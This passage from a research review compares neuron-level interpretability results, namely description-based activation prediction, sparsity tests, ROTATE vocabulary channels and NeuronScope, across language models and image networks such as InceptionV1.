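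Tigges and colleagues also replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, a more demanding test than predicting whether the neuron fires. The predicted values undid 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron. Predicted activations did much worse in the ResNet that Oikarinen and Weng tested, but the two results aren't directly comparable because Oikarinen and Weng's test covered the whole range of activations.

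In the Qwen model, the strong activations seem to matter most. The model's experts are small MLPs, and it uses only a few of them for each token. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. In the ResNet, by contrast, most of a channel's effect came from images outside the top 10%, though the images were ranked by the channel's average activation over the whole image. Zeroing weak activations position by position in an image network would be a fairer comparison.

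inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the sparsity test to 23 language models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest model and the largest, while the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The original test had also left one expert untouched, which the model uses for every token. With this expert's neurons included in the count, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. A small share does not necessarily leave a small number of neurons for a person to understand.

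Incomplete descriptions can still be useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons selected by their activity and output generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as single neurons in AlexNet did worse than fitted combinations of neurons.

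### Several components in one neuron

Other studies from 2026 split individual neurons into components. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduced ROTATE, which splits a neuron's weights without running the model on any text. Suppose a neuron reads from the stream with weights w = 0.8a + 0.6b, where a is a direction for sport and b is a perpendicular direction for cooking. The neuron responds to both. Subtracting the sport component leaves 0.6b, so the neuron should stop responding to sport but still respond to cooking.

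In a real model, nobody knows a and b in advance. ROTATE searches for a direction v that is close to w and strongly favours a few words over all others. It multiplies v by the matrix that turns the stream into word scores, giving a list of scores z, and minimises

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of z) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first term rewards a few extreme word scores, and the second keeps v close to the original weights. After finding one direction, the method hides the words that contributed most to it and searches again, up to 50 times. Avrahamy and colleagues call the results vocabulary channels, which are unrelated to the channels of a convolutional network.

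To check each channel, a language model described it and wrote 40 passages that matched the description and 40 that didn't. The channel passed if the neuron responded significantly more to the matching passages. The table shows the share of channels that passed in each layer, along with the result for the better of two methods based on SAE features.

| Method | Llama 3.1, layer 18 | Llama 3.1, layer 22 | Gemma 2, layer 4 | Gemma 2, layer 18 |
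|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 71% | 58% | 46% | 47% |
| SAE features | 49% | 46% | 34% | 37% |
| Random baseline | 25% | 20% | 17% | 24% |

The researchers also removed individual channels from the weights, which selectively suppressed the neuron's response to the matching inputs, as in the sport and cooking example. This is better evidence of separate components than a list of descriptions. But the number of channels doesn't show how many meanings a neuron has, because the method keeps searching for a set number of rounds. In three of the four layers, at least 42% of the channels also failed the test. The comparison with SAEs somewhat favours ROTATE, because the SAEs were trained to describe the residual stream, not to split up neurons.

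*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) started from the texts that activate a neuron most. One AI agent listed possible explanations, others broke them into simple conditions and grouped similar ones, and another revised each group's description to predict activations better. Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B needed about 4.5 to 5.5 descriptions on average. Those in two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, needed 2.2 to 2.5.

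These averages don't necessarily contradict Cammarata's claim that most neuron poles have one main job, because the two methods count different things. Suppose 90% of a neuron's effect comes from one use and the rest from four minor ones. Cammarata could say it has one main job, while NeuronScope could give it five descriptions. The groups in NeuronScope may also be related to each other, and their number depends on how finely the agents divide them. A better comparison would apply both methods to the same neurons and weight each use by its effect on the model.

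### What researchers have tested on image models

Most of these results come from language models alone. The table lists the closest evidence from image networks.

| Result | Where researchers tested it | Closest evidence from image networks |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits of neurons as small as circuits of SAE features | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 | Keeping 20 of 512 neurons in VGG-16 preserved most of the accuracy on one kind of scene, but with no comparison to SAE features |
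| Descriptions that predict firing | Qwen3.6 | Predicted activations had a correlation of 0.38 with real ones in a ResNet |
| Splitting a neuron's weights with ROTATE | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 | No direct equivalent |
| Several descriptions per neuron with NeuronScope | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen3 | Clusters of top images in an AlexNet-like network |
| Recursive generalization | Language models and InceptionV1 | Informal observations during training |

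ROTATE would be difficult to transfer to image classifiers, because it relies on comparing a neuron's weights with a large vocabulary. The nearest equivalent in an image classifier is its list of classes, and only the last layer connects to these directly. Liu and colleagues leave other kinds of data to future work.

Cammarata's essay contains new evidence about image networks. He now thinks that the neuron in GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape found in both. Olah and colleagues had argued against any such shared property. Researchers could test this interpretation as they tested curve detectors, by drawing plain V shapes at different sizes and angles. If these activated the neuron as strongly as cats and cars do, one description would fit all the regions it highlights.

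He also argues that the circuit in which a car detector feeds into dog neurons isn't an example of superposition. For the dog neurons to store the car, some later neuron would have to recover it from their combined activity, and he says none does. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind. This removes the best-known example of superposition in an image classifier, but superposition could still occur elsewhere in the network.

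The most important new result comes from retraining InceptionV1. The last layer of the original model had almost no easily interpretable neurons. Cammarata changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, kept the size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, and did not combine unrelated things.

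If this holds up, a shortage of neurons can't be the main reason for the mixtures in the original network, since the improved version had no more neurons. Earlier work on small networks by Elhage and colleagues suggested that rare features would share neurons when there were too few to go around, whereas the networks here seem to merge related features. But "easily interpretable" is a human judgement, and Szegedy and colleagues found that random directions can also look coherent. To measure how much of the improvement is specific to individual neurons, researchers could score the retrained networks with Network Dissection before and after rotating their axes, and label weak activations as well as strong ones.
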